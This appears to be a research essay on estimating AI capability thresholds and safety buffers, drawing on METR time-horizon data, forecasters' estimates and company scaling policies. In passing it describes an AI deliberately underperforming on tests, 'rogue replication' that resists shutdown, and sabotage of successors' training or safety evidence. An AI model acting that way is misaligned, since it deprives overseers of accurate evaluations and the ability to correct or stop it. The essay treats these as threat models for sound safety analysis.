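Any error that two models' measurements share cancels when the models are compared. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings and each model's own error has one of 0.33 (both invented figures), then each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings, but the difference between the two models has one of only 0.47. If all the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the difference would be 0.85.

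Errors cancel fully only if they affect both models equally. In March, METR (2026) said that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling, but had affected earlier models less. Using stronger engineers on harder tasks would distort the long end of the scale more than the short end, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had done this. Cheating also varies from model to model.

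A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. For some models in this range, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The relationship was close to linear elsewhere, and when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' underlying ability instead of their horizons, the result nearly matched METR's chart. However, they see no reason why the pattern should continue for longer tasks. If tasks within a company's two-doubling buffer are also about equally hard,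 a small improvement might be enough to cross it.

Changing the task set is one way to check for such problems. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set, and the new figures generally fell within the earlier intervals. This supports the intervals as estimates of sampling error, but it reveals little about errors that both sets share, such as any caused by the kind of people METR recruits.

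### Ability that the test does not bring out

The intervals describe how a model performed in METR's tests, with METR's tools. They do not account for under-elicitation, where better prompting or tooling would have improved its performance. This error mostly leads to underestimates, because a model that succeeds at a task without cheating has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too.

A recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark run by the organization ARC Prize, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software, which lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The same model scored 99.9%, at a lower cost, with other software that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. This gap doesn't translate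 into doublings of time horizon, and it may be unusually large because the test depends so much on memory. But it shows that a score is hard to interpret without a description of the tools used. Someone who tested the model only with the standard software could have concluded that over a third of the test was beyond it.

Users and the developer go on improving prompts and tools after testing ends, and the developer may train the model further. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveys such techniques and estimates that most of them improved performance by as much as using more than five times the compute in the original training would have. For some, the figure was more than twenty times, although fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The paper covers much weaker models, and a fivefold increase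 in training compute doesn't correspond to a fixed number of doublings in time horizon. But it shows why a test result can become outdated even if the underlying model stays the same.

Outside evaluators often have little time to look for such improvements. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities and used five tasks. It called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

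A low score is even weaker evidence of what a model would do elsewhere when the model can easily recognize that it is being tested. A misaligned model might perform badly on purpose if it expected a high score to bring restrictions. High scores are not affected in this way. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation, though that is not evidence that the model held back.

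### Tests and real work

A test can also overstate what a model can do in practice. Witkin points out that METR's original tasks are scored automatically, rarely punish mistakes, and involve no other agents, so they are less messy than real projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This puts the 50% horizon at roughly three hours or less, about two doublings below the lowest of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain kinds of code.

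*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* claims a much larger gap. It finds that, at an 80% success rate, horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times as long as Google's imply, a difference of more than five doublings in each case. Both figures depend on the author's own reconstruction, and an agent may fail at a company's everyday work as much because of missing context or a vague request as because it lacks ability.

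The gap does no harm if a company states both its model's capability and the danger threshold in the same units. But if it asks experts how long a real project a model would have to complete to escape, and then compares their answer with the model's benchmark horizon, it will overestimate how close the model is to danger. Under-elicitation makes the model seem further from danger than it is, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

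### Combining the two uncertainties

If the errors in the measured capability and the estimated threshold are independent and roughly normal, their variances add, as those of the location and the slope did earlier. For the company with 2 doublings of location uncertainty, a measurement error of 0.6, like that for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, barely changes the total:

```
total uncertainty = √(0.6² + 2²) = √4.36 ≈ 2.1 doublings
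```

Better testing alone does little to reduce the expected risk when a company is very uncertain about where the threshold lies. If a model's measured horizon is 32 hours, the chance that it is past the threshold is 16.9% and the expected risk is 1.7%. With the same result from a perfect test, the expected risk would be 1.6%. If the company kept its imperfect test but halved its uncertainty about the threshold, with the same best guess of 128 hours, the expected risk would fall to 0.4%.

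Measurement error is the larger source of uncertainty for the better-informed company, whose uncertainty about the threshold's location is half a doubling. A measurement error of 0.6 doublings accounts for over half of the total variance and raises the company's expected risk at 32 hours from 0.0003% to 0.05%, a more than 160-fold increase. Measurement error can also be the larger source for a poorly informed company if its test is imprecise enough. With the 2.5 doublings of measurement uncertainty that remained for GPT-5.6 Sol after METR discarded the cheating attempts, that company's total uncertainty would be 3.2 doublings, and the test would contribute more of it than the threshold's location.

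Systematic errors do not shrink in this way, because they shift the estimate instead of widening its interval. If better tools would double the model's horizon, the uncertain company's expected risk at a measured 32 hours is 3.2%, not 1.7%. For this company, finding out how much capability its test failed to elicit is far more useful than narrowing the statistical interval.

The variances also don't simply add if the errors are correlated. A company might estimate the danger threshold by studying an older model and judging that danger begins three doublings above it. If the company tests the new model on the same tasks, the shared errors largely cancel, and the total uncertainty is smaller than adding the variances would imply.

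Better testing matters most for deciding whether a model has crossed a written red line, because the answer doesn't depend on where the danger threshold is. If the red line is at 32 hours and a model is measured at 16 hours, with an error of 0.6 doublings, there is about a one in twenty chance that the model has already crossed the line.

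## How precisely the dangerous level can be located

When a test goes well, it measures a model's time horizon with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.9 doublings. The horizon a model would need to cause a catastrophe is much harder to estimate, because no model has caused one. For loss of control, the best substitute for direct evidence is a set of forecasts about an earlier milestone, the point at which AI can do all of an AI company's programming.

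### What forecasters think an automated coder needs

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system per human research engineer on 5% of its computing budget. Lifland and Jurkovic each gave a probability distribution for the time horizon such a system would need. They accounted for the speed and computing requirements in a separate step.

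They used the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. It is typically a quarter or a fifth of the 50% horizon. They measured it in working time, so a year is 2,000 hours.

Lifland's median was 10 years, with an 80% interval from 1 month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's was a month and a half, with an interval from 16 hours to 2 years. On a normal curve, an 80% interval spans 2.56 standard deviations:

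```
Lifland:   log₂(1,200 years / 1 month) = 13.8 doublings → standard deviation 5.4
Jurkovic:  log₂(4,000 hours / 16 hours) = 8.0 doublings → standard deviation 3.1
```

Both are wider than the 2 doublings in the worked example. The two medians are also 6.3 doublings apart, although the forecasters worked together and had the same data. Lifland's distribution gives a two-in-three chance that the requirement is more than 2 years, while Jurkovic's gives 10%.

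The table shows the chance, under each distribution, that a given 80% horizon is already long enough.

| 80% time horizon | Jurkovic | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 2.8% |
| 64 hours | 26% | 6.2% |
| 250 hours | 50% | 12% |
| 2,000 hours (1 year) | 83% | 27% |
| 20,000 hours (10 years) | 98% | 50% |

Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of at least 3 or 4 hours. At 4 hours, the two forecasters' probabilities differ by a factor of 2.4, even though their medians differ by a factor of 80. Lifland expected a much higher requirement, but he was unsure enough to leave some probability at the low end. Replacing the normal curves with heavier-tailed logistic ones gives probabilities of 3.0% and 1.6%, so the comparison doesn't depend much on the choice of curve. By 64 hours, the probabilities differ by a factor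 of four.

Much of Lifland's uncertainty comes from translating between real work and test tasks. Lifland first forecasts a requirement for real work, timed against the best human engineers, with a median of 6 months and an 80% interval from 1 week to 12 years, a standard deviation of 3.6 doublings. Translating this to METR's test tasks multiplies the median by 20 and raises the standard deviation to 5.4 doublings. If the two sources of error are independent, the translation accounts for more than half of the variance. It also explains the figure of 1,200 years, which is too long to check by timing a person and reflects the possibility that success on test tasks is a very poor guide to success at real work.

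The measured time horizon also depends on the test tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times as long on one class of easily checked software tasks as on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of 4 and now considers more than 100 plausible. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, so a threshold such as "danger begins at 1,000 hours" means little unless it specifies the tasks.

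### Whether every doubling is the same distance

These widths may overstate the uncertainty about how much AI progress is needed. Lifland and Jurkovic gave about the same probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before as to all doublings taking equally long. The argument for shrinking doubling times is that someone who can manage a one-month project needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one.

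Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which was their median estimate. If all doublings take that long, Lifland's interval of 13.8 doublings corresponds to 62 months of progress. If each takes 10% less time, then n doublings take

```
4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months
```

Starting from the 15-minute horizon of early 2025, a model would reach a 1-month horizon after 28 months and a 1,200-year horizon after 41 months, so the same interval is now only 13 months wide. The formula gives at most 45 months for reaching any horizon, and by then the horizon would be infinite. An infinite horizon can be meaningful, because an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite horizon.

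Neither pattern is established, and forecasts depend heavily on which one is assumed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes a later model by Lifland and others because a single parameter, which controls whether doublings get easier, could move its forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

The later model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. It uses a less demanding milestone, the automated coder, which a company has reached when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo called the required 80% horizon "kinda up in the air" and wondered whether one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed, a range of more than 10 doublings.

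Three months later he lowered his median from 3 years to 1, which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". A model's measured horizon doesn't show what horizon full automation would require. Presumably the model was more useful than he had expected at its horizon, which suggested that full automation would need less than he had thought. The revision of 1.6 doublings is small compared with the range he had considered in December, so it doesn't show that he had been overconfident. But one impressive model was enough to cut the median by two thirds, which shows that the median rests on little evidence.

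### From automated coding to loss of control

An automated coder is a precursor of loss of control, but a company could have one without a catastrophe following. METR treats two abilities as precursors of an AI takeover. One is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise making AI progress accelerate explosively. The other is "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of people and keeps them despite attempts to shut it down. METR thinks the risk of takeover is probably low if models have neither ability.

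METR used these precursors in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It projected that the 50% horizon of OpenAI's models would probably stay below 20 hours until April 2026, and judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a catastrophe by either route. To speed up researchers tenfold, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision, because if people still spend more than a tenth of the original time checking and correcting the AI's code, the speed-up is less than tenfold however fast the AI writes it. METR expected rogue replication to require a much more reliable model, because fraud investigators and the police would be working against it.

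The judgement gives a lower bound on the danger threshold for these two routes, but no upper bound. It also no longer covers the best models, since the interval for Mythos Preview extends to 55 hours.

METR also mentions a route that bypasses both precursors, in which AI systems sabotage work at AI companies or other institutions that rely on them. Sabotage may require less ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a separate threshold for it, which requires only "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge" in systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Such a system could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

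The danger threshold for loss of control could therefore lie above or below the level needed for automated coding, by an unknown amount. If that gap is independent of the coding level and has a standard deviation of 2 doublings, the overall standard deviation rises from Jurkovic's 3.1 doublings to 3.7.

### Which event the threshold marks

Policies on AI research use "acceleration" to refer to several different events. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' wording and proposed a common minimum. The table adds METR's precursor.

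| Source | What speeds up | By how much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | AI researchers | more than 10 times | researchers without AI |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI progress | 2 years' worth in 1 | 2018–2024 |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | AI progress | 2 times | the rate expected without significant AI contributions |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI progress | 5 times, for several months | 2024 |
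| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI progress | "substantially" | historical rates |
| Anterola and colleagues | AI progress | 5 times, for at least 3 months | a company's own fixed trend |

The limits of two and five times the usual rate of progress can amount to the same gain. Two years of progress in one year is 12 months more than usual, and so is 15 months of progress in three months, which is five times the usual rate. But a company could progress at three times the usual rate for a year, and so gain 24 extra months, without ever reaching five times.

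METR's tenfold speed-up can't be compared directly with the others, because faster researchers don't produce proportionately faster progress. They still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments. In one of Lifland and Jurkovic's examples, a 50% gain in researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic progress by only 15%.

Their forecast also allows a rough comparison between the superhuman coder and the companies' thresholds. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times. They assumed that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and more computing power for the rest. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress becomes 4.75 times as fast on Lifland's median and 3.25 times on Jurkovic's. Both are above Anthropic's limit of two and below the proposed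 limit of five. But at the low end of Lifland's 80% interval, the figure is 1.75, so a company might have a superhuman coder without crossing either limit.

Anterola and colleagues tried out their rule on Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, it scored 161. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 about four and a half months earlier:

```
recent rate:    (161 − 145) / 134 days × 365 = 43.6 points a year
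baseline rate:  (138 − 122) / 357 days × 365 = 16.4 points a year
ratio:          43.6 / 16.4 = 2.66
```

Mythos Preview was therefore well short of five times the trend. It would have exceeded a limit of two, provided that AI caused the acceleration. The ratio is rough because the baseline comes from only two earlier models and the scores had to be read off a chart. METR's later estimate of 1.9, which uses a different method and period, is also clearly below five.

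The rule also detects acceleration late. A model's score reflects research done before the model existed, so its own contribution appears only in its successors' scores. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because they want a minimum that every company can agree to, but it makes the rule less suitable as a warning.

Definitions of loss of control differ in the same way. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers expect it once AI is more intelligent than people, others refer explicitly to superintelligence, and one definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". The outcomes range from serious damage that people can still contain at great cost to human extinction. Stix and colleagues distinguish these outcomes by severity and by how hard they are to stop, but do not say how capable an AI system must be to cause each one.

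Disagreement about which event matters can look like uncertainty about the capability level at which it happens. Suppose one expert is considering a damaging but containable escape and another is considering extinction. Each knows their own event's threshold to within one doubling, and their best guesses are 8 doublings apart. Averaging their distributions gives a standard deviation of 4.1 doublings, nearly all of which comes from the experts considering different events. More research on AI capabilities would not reduce that part. A company that wants to prevent both events should use the lower threshold rather than the average.

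Lifland and Jurkovic, by contrast, defined the event together and still gave medians 6.3 doublings apart. They therefore disagree about where the dangerous level lies, though some of the gap may come from differences in how they understood long horizons.

Misuse thresholds can be worded so loosely that it is hard to tell when a model has crossed them. Anthropic's upper threshold for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give "significant help" in creating novel ones. Anterola and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, many models already meet this threshold if it is read literally, which is not the risk the company had in mind. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes additional expected harm, so a model can cross one company's threshold without crossing the other's. Meta's framework is unusually concrete.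 *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* shows that one scenario in Meta's framework concerns software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, a difficulty that can at least be measured in human working time.

### Testing a suspected threshold

Biology is one of the few fields in which researchers have directly tested whether models had reached a suspected threshold. Many companies worried that AI would enable people with little training to do dangerous laboratory work. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial with 153 novices, some of whom had help from mid-2025 language models. On the primary endpoint, 5.2% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

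If the groups were nearly equal in size, these percentages correspond to four and five people. Because so few people succeeded, the ratio of the two success rates is very uncertain. A rough calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.8, a width of 3.7 doublings. The language models of mid-2025 may have made novices several times less likely to succeed or almost three times more likely. The trial would have needed over 600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%.

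The result is still evidence against the fear that those models would turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of the people who had access to them failed. Written tests had suggested more reason to worry. According to Anterola and colleagues, the best models now score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for human experts. It is evidently easier for a model to answer questions about laboratory work than to enable a novice to do it.

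The trial can't show what later models would do. Scores on the virology test rose from about 35% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and nobody knows how much difference that gain would make in a laboratory. The trial also can't show how much a model would help an expert, because it tested novices. An expert already has the practical skills and may lack only a piece of information.

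Anthropic's own trials with experts don't settle this either. Participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Opus 4 as without it and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the warning level of 2 the company had set in advance. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals. Anterola and colleagues point out that the apparent rise and fall could both be noise, or that the newer model may have recognized the test and given less help than it could.

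For these reasons, Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not yet set a minimum threshold for biology. In cybersecurity, researchers can compare a risk estimate with records of attacks, successes and losses. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers cannot observe any of the three. They can use expert judgement instead, but they have no outcomes to check it against.

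### Why the threshold moves

The danger threshold can move while the model stays the same. The ability a model needs to be dangerous depends on the obstacles in its way, what people have already given it, and how many copies are running, and any of these can change.

Defences can move the threshold in either direction. Better fraud detection raises the level of ability that an AI system needs to pay for its own computers. In biology, Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of succeeding at each stage of an attack. Suppose there are four stages. An attacker has a 20% chance at each of the two that depend mainly on information, and a 1% chance at each of the two that depend on equipment and practical skill:

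```
before:                    0.2 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 4 in a million
much better information:   0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 81 in a million
easier laboratory work:    0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1   = 400 in a million
```

In an example with invented numbers, a much better language model raises the overall chance of success about twentyfold, while laboratory automation that makes the practical stages ten times as likely to succeed raises it a hundredfold, even if the language model doesn't improve. Anterola and colleagues think the practical barriers still hold but are weakening. They also warn that multiplying the chances of each stage understates the risk when a stage has several alternative routes, because an attacker needs only one to work.

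More access lowers the danger threshold, because an AI system doesn't need the ability to obtain what it already has. Stix and colleagues distinguish where a system is deployed, which resources and tools it can reach, and what it has permission to do. An AI agent with an administrator's permissions can skip the step of acquiring them, which may be the hardest one. Giving more people access to the same model raises the conditional risk but doesn't lower the threshold.

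METR's curve gives an estimate of the effect of running many copies. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, a model's odds of completing a task double each time its horizon doubles. A single copy has an even chance at a 100-hour task if its 50% horizon is 100 hours. Ten copies working independently have an even chance that at least one succeeds if each has a 6.7% chance. Those are odds of 1 to 14, which a model reaches with a 50% horizon of about 7 hours. Ten copies thus lower the required horizon by up to 3.8 doublings, and a hundred by up to 7.2.

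The real reduction from repeated attempts is likely to be much smaller. The earlier findings on repeated attempts suggest that copies of one model tend to fail at the same tasks, and a failed escape may alert the people guarding against the next. But copies that divide the work could do things that none could do alone. A threshold estimated for one copy in a test may therefore be several doublings too high for a company that runs thousands of copies.

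### How much to trust the stated intervals

Nobody can check the forecasters' intervals against outcomes yet, because no company is known to have reached the forecast milestones. The forecasters themselves warn that the numbers are rough. AI Futures Project writes that only some of its model's parameters are based on data and calls the others "intuitive guesses". In the LessWrong discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster gave a set of dates, corrected them after further thought, and said that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

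Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. The milestones differ, but a 69-year gap is hard to justify. Researchers also gave very different answers when asked how likely a milestone was by a given year than when asked in what year it would reach a given probability. A survey about capability thresholds would probably have the same problems.

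Agreement between forecasters would be only weak evidence that they are right, because most of them start from the same METR data. A mistake about how METR's tasks relate to real work would affect every forecast that uses those data.

These problems are reasons to distrust the medians, and especially the narrow intervals. The annual cost of cybercrime is a useful comparison because cybercrime happens constantly and leaves records. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate of about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which corresponds to a standard deviation of one doubling. It would be surprising if estimates of a threshold that no AI system has crossed could be that precise, though dollars and task lengths are not strictly comparable.

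A standard deviation of three to five doublings on METR's scale is defensible for the milestone of full coding automation. This range reflects Jurkovic's and Lifland's stated uncertainty, and weighting their two distributions equally gives a standard deviation of 5.4 doublings. These forecasts do not directly estimate the threshold for loss of control itself. Locating that threshold to within one or two doublings would require evidence that ties it to something observable, such as a step that every route to catastrophe requires. Without such evidence, three doublings is a reasonable minimum uncertainty for planning, although this figure is a judgement.

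In the worked example, raising the standard deviation from 2 doublings to 3 would raise the expected risk of the 32-hour model from 1.6% to 2.5%, and raising it to 5 would bring the risk to 3.4%. The best guess matters even more. Kokotajlo's moved by 1.6 doublings. If the best guess in the example fell by that much, from 128 hours to 43, the expected risk with a standard deviation of 3 doublings would rise from 2.5% to 4.4%.

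Experience with harmless models does little to narrow the range. A company that sees AI has not replaced its programmers can rule out the lowest part of the distribution for an automated coder, but at an 80% horizon of 4 hours, this removes only 1% to 3% of the probability. Measuring how much AI speeds up the company's own programmers might help more. Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate from such measurements rather than from time horizons, because they track what matters and don't require a guess about the length of task an automated coder must be able to do. When he wrote this in December 2025, there was no good series of these measurements.

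## How far below a red line to stop

Expected risk rises gradually with capability, so there is no obvious place to stop. A company can decide how much risk it will tolerate and stop when the expected risk reaches that amount. Or it can weigh each further gain in capability against the harm it might bring, and stop when the next gain is no longer worth it.

### Fixing a tolerable risk

Let r be the highest expected risk the company will accept. Since the expected risk is p × F(c), the company can continue as long as F(c) is at most r / p:

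```
stop at c*, where F(c*) = r / p
buffer = best guess of T − c*
if T is normal with standard deviation σ:  buffer = z × σ
```

Here z is the number of standard deviations below the mean at which the lower tail of a normal curve has probability r / p.

The company in the worked example has a best guess of 128 hours, a standard deviation of 2 doublings and a conditional risk of 10%. If it accepts an expected risk of 0.1%, then r / p is 1% and z is 2.33. The buffer is 4.7 doublings, so the company must stop at about 5 hours. In the more recent of two trends that METR describes, time horizons double every four months. At that pace, the company would stop 19 months before it expected to reach 128 hours.

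The table gives the buffer for other beliefs about the threshold, with the same best guess, conditional risk and limit.

| Belief about the threshold | Buffer in doublings | Stop at | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.3 | 26 hours | 9 |
| Normal, standard deviation 2 | 4.7 | 5 hours | 19 |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 7.0 | 1 hour | 28 |
| Student's t, scale 2 | 9.1 | 14 minutes | 36 |
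| Normal, standard deviation 5.4 | 12.6 | just over 1 minute | 50 |

The last row uses the width of Lifland's forecast for a superhuman coder. A buffer that wide would rule out almost any useful model.

Halving the uncertainty halves the buffer, and better safeguards help about as much. Safeguards that cut the conditional risk from 10% to 1% let the company accept a 10% chance of being past the threshold, which shrinks the buffer from 4.7 doublings to 2.6. If they cut the risk to 0.1%, the company needs no buffer, but it would then depend entirely on its estimate of p.

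The fourth row uses Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails than the normal. It is also slightly wider in the middle, giving a 61% chance that the threshold lies between 32 and 512 hours, where the normal curve gives 68%. If we narrow it until it also gives 68%, the buffer is still 7.6 doublings, which puts the stopping point at 40 minutes. An expert's estimate of "probably between 32 and 512 hours" is consistent with both the normal curve and the narrowed t curve, but switching from the first to the second moves the stopping point from 5 hours to 40 minutes.

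The choice of distribution matters more when the limit is stricter. Lowering the limit from 0.1% to 0.01% adds 1.5 doublings to the buffer under the normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, but more than 11 under the t distribution in the table.

### Weighing the next step

The second rule compares costs and benefits. Let H be the harm of the catastrophe and B the benefit of one more doubling, in the same units. A small step adds p × f(c) to the expected risk for each doubling of capability, so the company should stop where

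```
p × f(c) × H = B
```

Suppose a doubling brings a benefit worth one thousandth of the harm. With p at 10%, the company should stop where the density f(c) reaches 1% per doubling, which is at 4.3 hours, 4.9 doublings below the best guess. If the benefit is ten times as large, the company should go on to 25 hours, where the expected risk is 1.2%. If the benefit is worth more than 2% of the harm, the company should never stop, because even at the peak of the normal curve a doubling adds only two percentage points of risk.

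This rule is less sensitive to the tail because it uses only the density at the stopping point, while the first rule adds up all the probability below that point. With the t distribution from the table and a benefit of one thousandth, the buffer grows from 4.9 doublings to 6.3 under this rule, compared with 4.7 to 9.1 under the first.

But it has two weaknesses of its own. One is that the density falls again above the best guess, so steps that were too dangerous at 128 hours look worthwhile much further up. The company that stops at 25 hours does so because a doubling is worth 1% of the harm. Continuing through the whole dangerous range would add 8.8 percentage points of risk. If the company expected each of the next nine doublings to be worth 1% too, it would do better to continue. The rule therefore works only if the benefits of further progress are small or short-lived compared with the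 catastrophe.

The other weakness is that the answer depends on whose harms and benefits count. A company that keeps the whole benefit but would suffer only a tenth of the harm will act as if the benefit were ten times larger. It will stop at 25 hours, although everyone else would want it to stop at 4.3 hours. A fixed limit on risk avoids this problem if someone other than the company sets it.

### Capability gained between tests

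Both rules give a level that the model should not exceed. The company knows only where the model was at its last test, and further training, better tools or better prompts may have improved it since. The test therefore has to trigger a response early enough to allow for that growth:

```
buffer = z × √(σ_location² + σ_test²) + growth between tests
```

With a test error of 0.6 doublings, the first term is 2.33 × 2.09, or 4.9 doublings. If the company tests every three months and horizons double every four months, it must add 0.75 doublings for growth between tests. The total is 5.6 doublings, so the company must stop when it measures a horizon of 2.6 hours. If it tests every six months, it must stop at 1.6 hours.

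Random test error adds only 0.2 doublings to the buffer, while growth and any known under-elicitation add their full amounts. A cautious company would also allow for faster-than-average growth, especially before a large training run.

### Margins in nuclear engineering and toxicology

Nuclear engineers set a similar margin when they judge how strong an earthquake a pump or a wall can withstand. They start from the median capacity, the strength of shaking at which they expect failure to be as likely as not. Around it they estimate two kinds of spread on a logarithmic scale. One, β_R, is randomness, because two earthquakes of the same nominal strength shake a pump differently. The other, β_U, is the engineers' ignorance of the true median. They then calculate a much lower capacity, known as the HCLPF, for "high confidence of low probability of failure":

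```
HCLPF = median capacity × exp(−1.645 × (β_R + β_U))
```

At this level the engineers are 95% confident that the chance of failure is at most 5%. A pump with a median capacity of 0.9 g (where g is the acceleration due to gravity), a β_R of 0.25 and a β_U of 0.35 would have an HCLPF of 0.9 × exp(−0.987), or 0.34 g, which is 1.4 doublings below the median. The three input figures are invented but plausible.

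An AI company could use the same method if risk rose gradually. If the slope were half a doubling and the uncertainty about its location were 2 doublings, the buffer would be 1.645 × 2.5, or 4.1 doublings, and the company would stop at 7.4 hours. It could be 95% confident that the risk was at most 5% of p, or 0.5%. But a margin based on a confidence level does not by itself keep expected risk below a given limit. The expected risk here would be 0.23%, more than twice the limit in the worked example, and much of it comes from the 5% of cases that the confidence statement leaves out.

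Separating the two spreads also shows engineers what further work can achieve. Testing more pumps reduces the engineers' ignorance but not the randomness of earthquakes. In the AI example, nearly all the spread comes from ignorance, so in principle research could remove the need for most of the buffer.

Toxicologists traditionally take the highest dose at which a study found no harm in animals and divide it by ten, because people may be more sensitive than animals. They divide by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the acceptable dose for people would be 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. Regulators may divide further when the studies are short or incomplete. Each factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so the usual hundredfold margin is 6.6 doublings.

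Multiplying the factors assumes that both problems are severe at once. Suppose each factor of ten covers 95% of cases, and the two differences are independent and normal on a logarithmic scale. The variances then add, as before, and a combined factor of 26 would cover 95% of cases. That is almost two doublings smaller than the factor of 100 from multiplying.

Engineers and toxicologists have evidence that AI companies lack. Engineers shake equipment on test tables until it fails, and they inspect industrial plants after real earthquakes. Toxicologists raise the dose until animals fall ill, so they know where harm begins in at least one species, and they have measured how much people vary in sensitivity. An AI company can point to models that have been in use without a catastrophe, which is a little like a dose that did no harm. But it can't keep releasing more capable models until one causes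 a catastrophe. The closest substitute for an animal study is a model's escape in a simulated environment, and nobody knows how well such an escape predicts what would happen in the real world.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, specified the size of its buffer. It measured capability by effective compute, which is roughly how much computing power it would have taken to train the model without improvements in training methods. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at its "actual threshold of concern". It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

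The testing interval uses up most of this buffer. Suppose a model narrowly avoids triggering a test. By the next test its effective compute may have grown almost fourfold:

```
6 / 4 = 1.5
```

In the worst case, only a factor of 1.5 remains to cover all other errors, including poor elicitation. Anthropic anticipated that higher capability levels might require tests at every doubling, which would have left a factor of three.

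A doubling of effective compute is not the same as a doubling of time horizon, and the policy gives no way to convert between them. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year while time horizons doubled every four months. The sixfold buffer would then be 2.3 doublings of time horizon, and the remaining factor of 1.5 would be about half a doubling. For a company with 2 doublings of location uncertainty and a conditional risk of 10%, the expected risk is 1.2% with a buffer of 2.3 doublings and 4% with a buffer of half a doubling.

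The comparison is a little unfair, because Anthropic's buffer was meant to stop training from overshooting a threshold that the policy treated as known. It did not allow for the threshold being in the wrong place. The policy even treated a buffer of more than six as too conservative. If a test triggered and Anthropic found that the buffer had been that large, the company would pause, write new tests and then continue training.

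If the model was close to the threshold, Anthropic would keep training paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would immediately lock down access to it and consider deleting it. If a model already on sale turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop accepting new customers for it, but it expected the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

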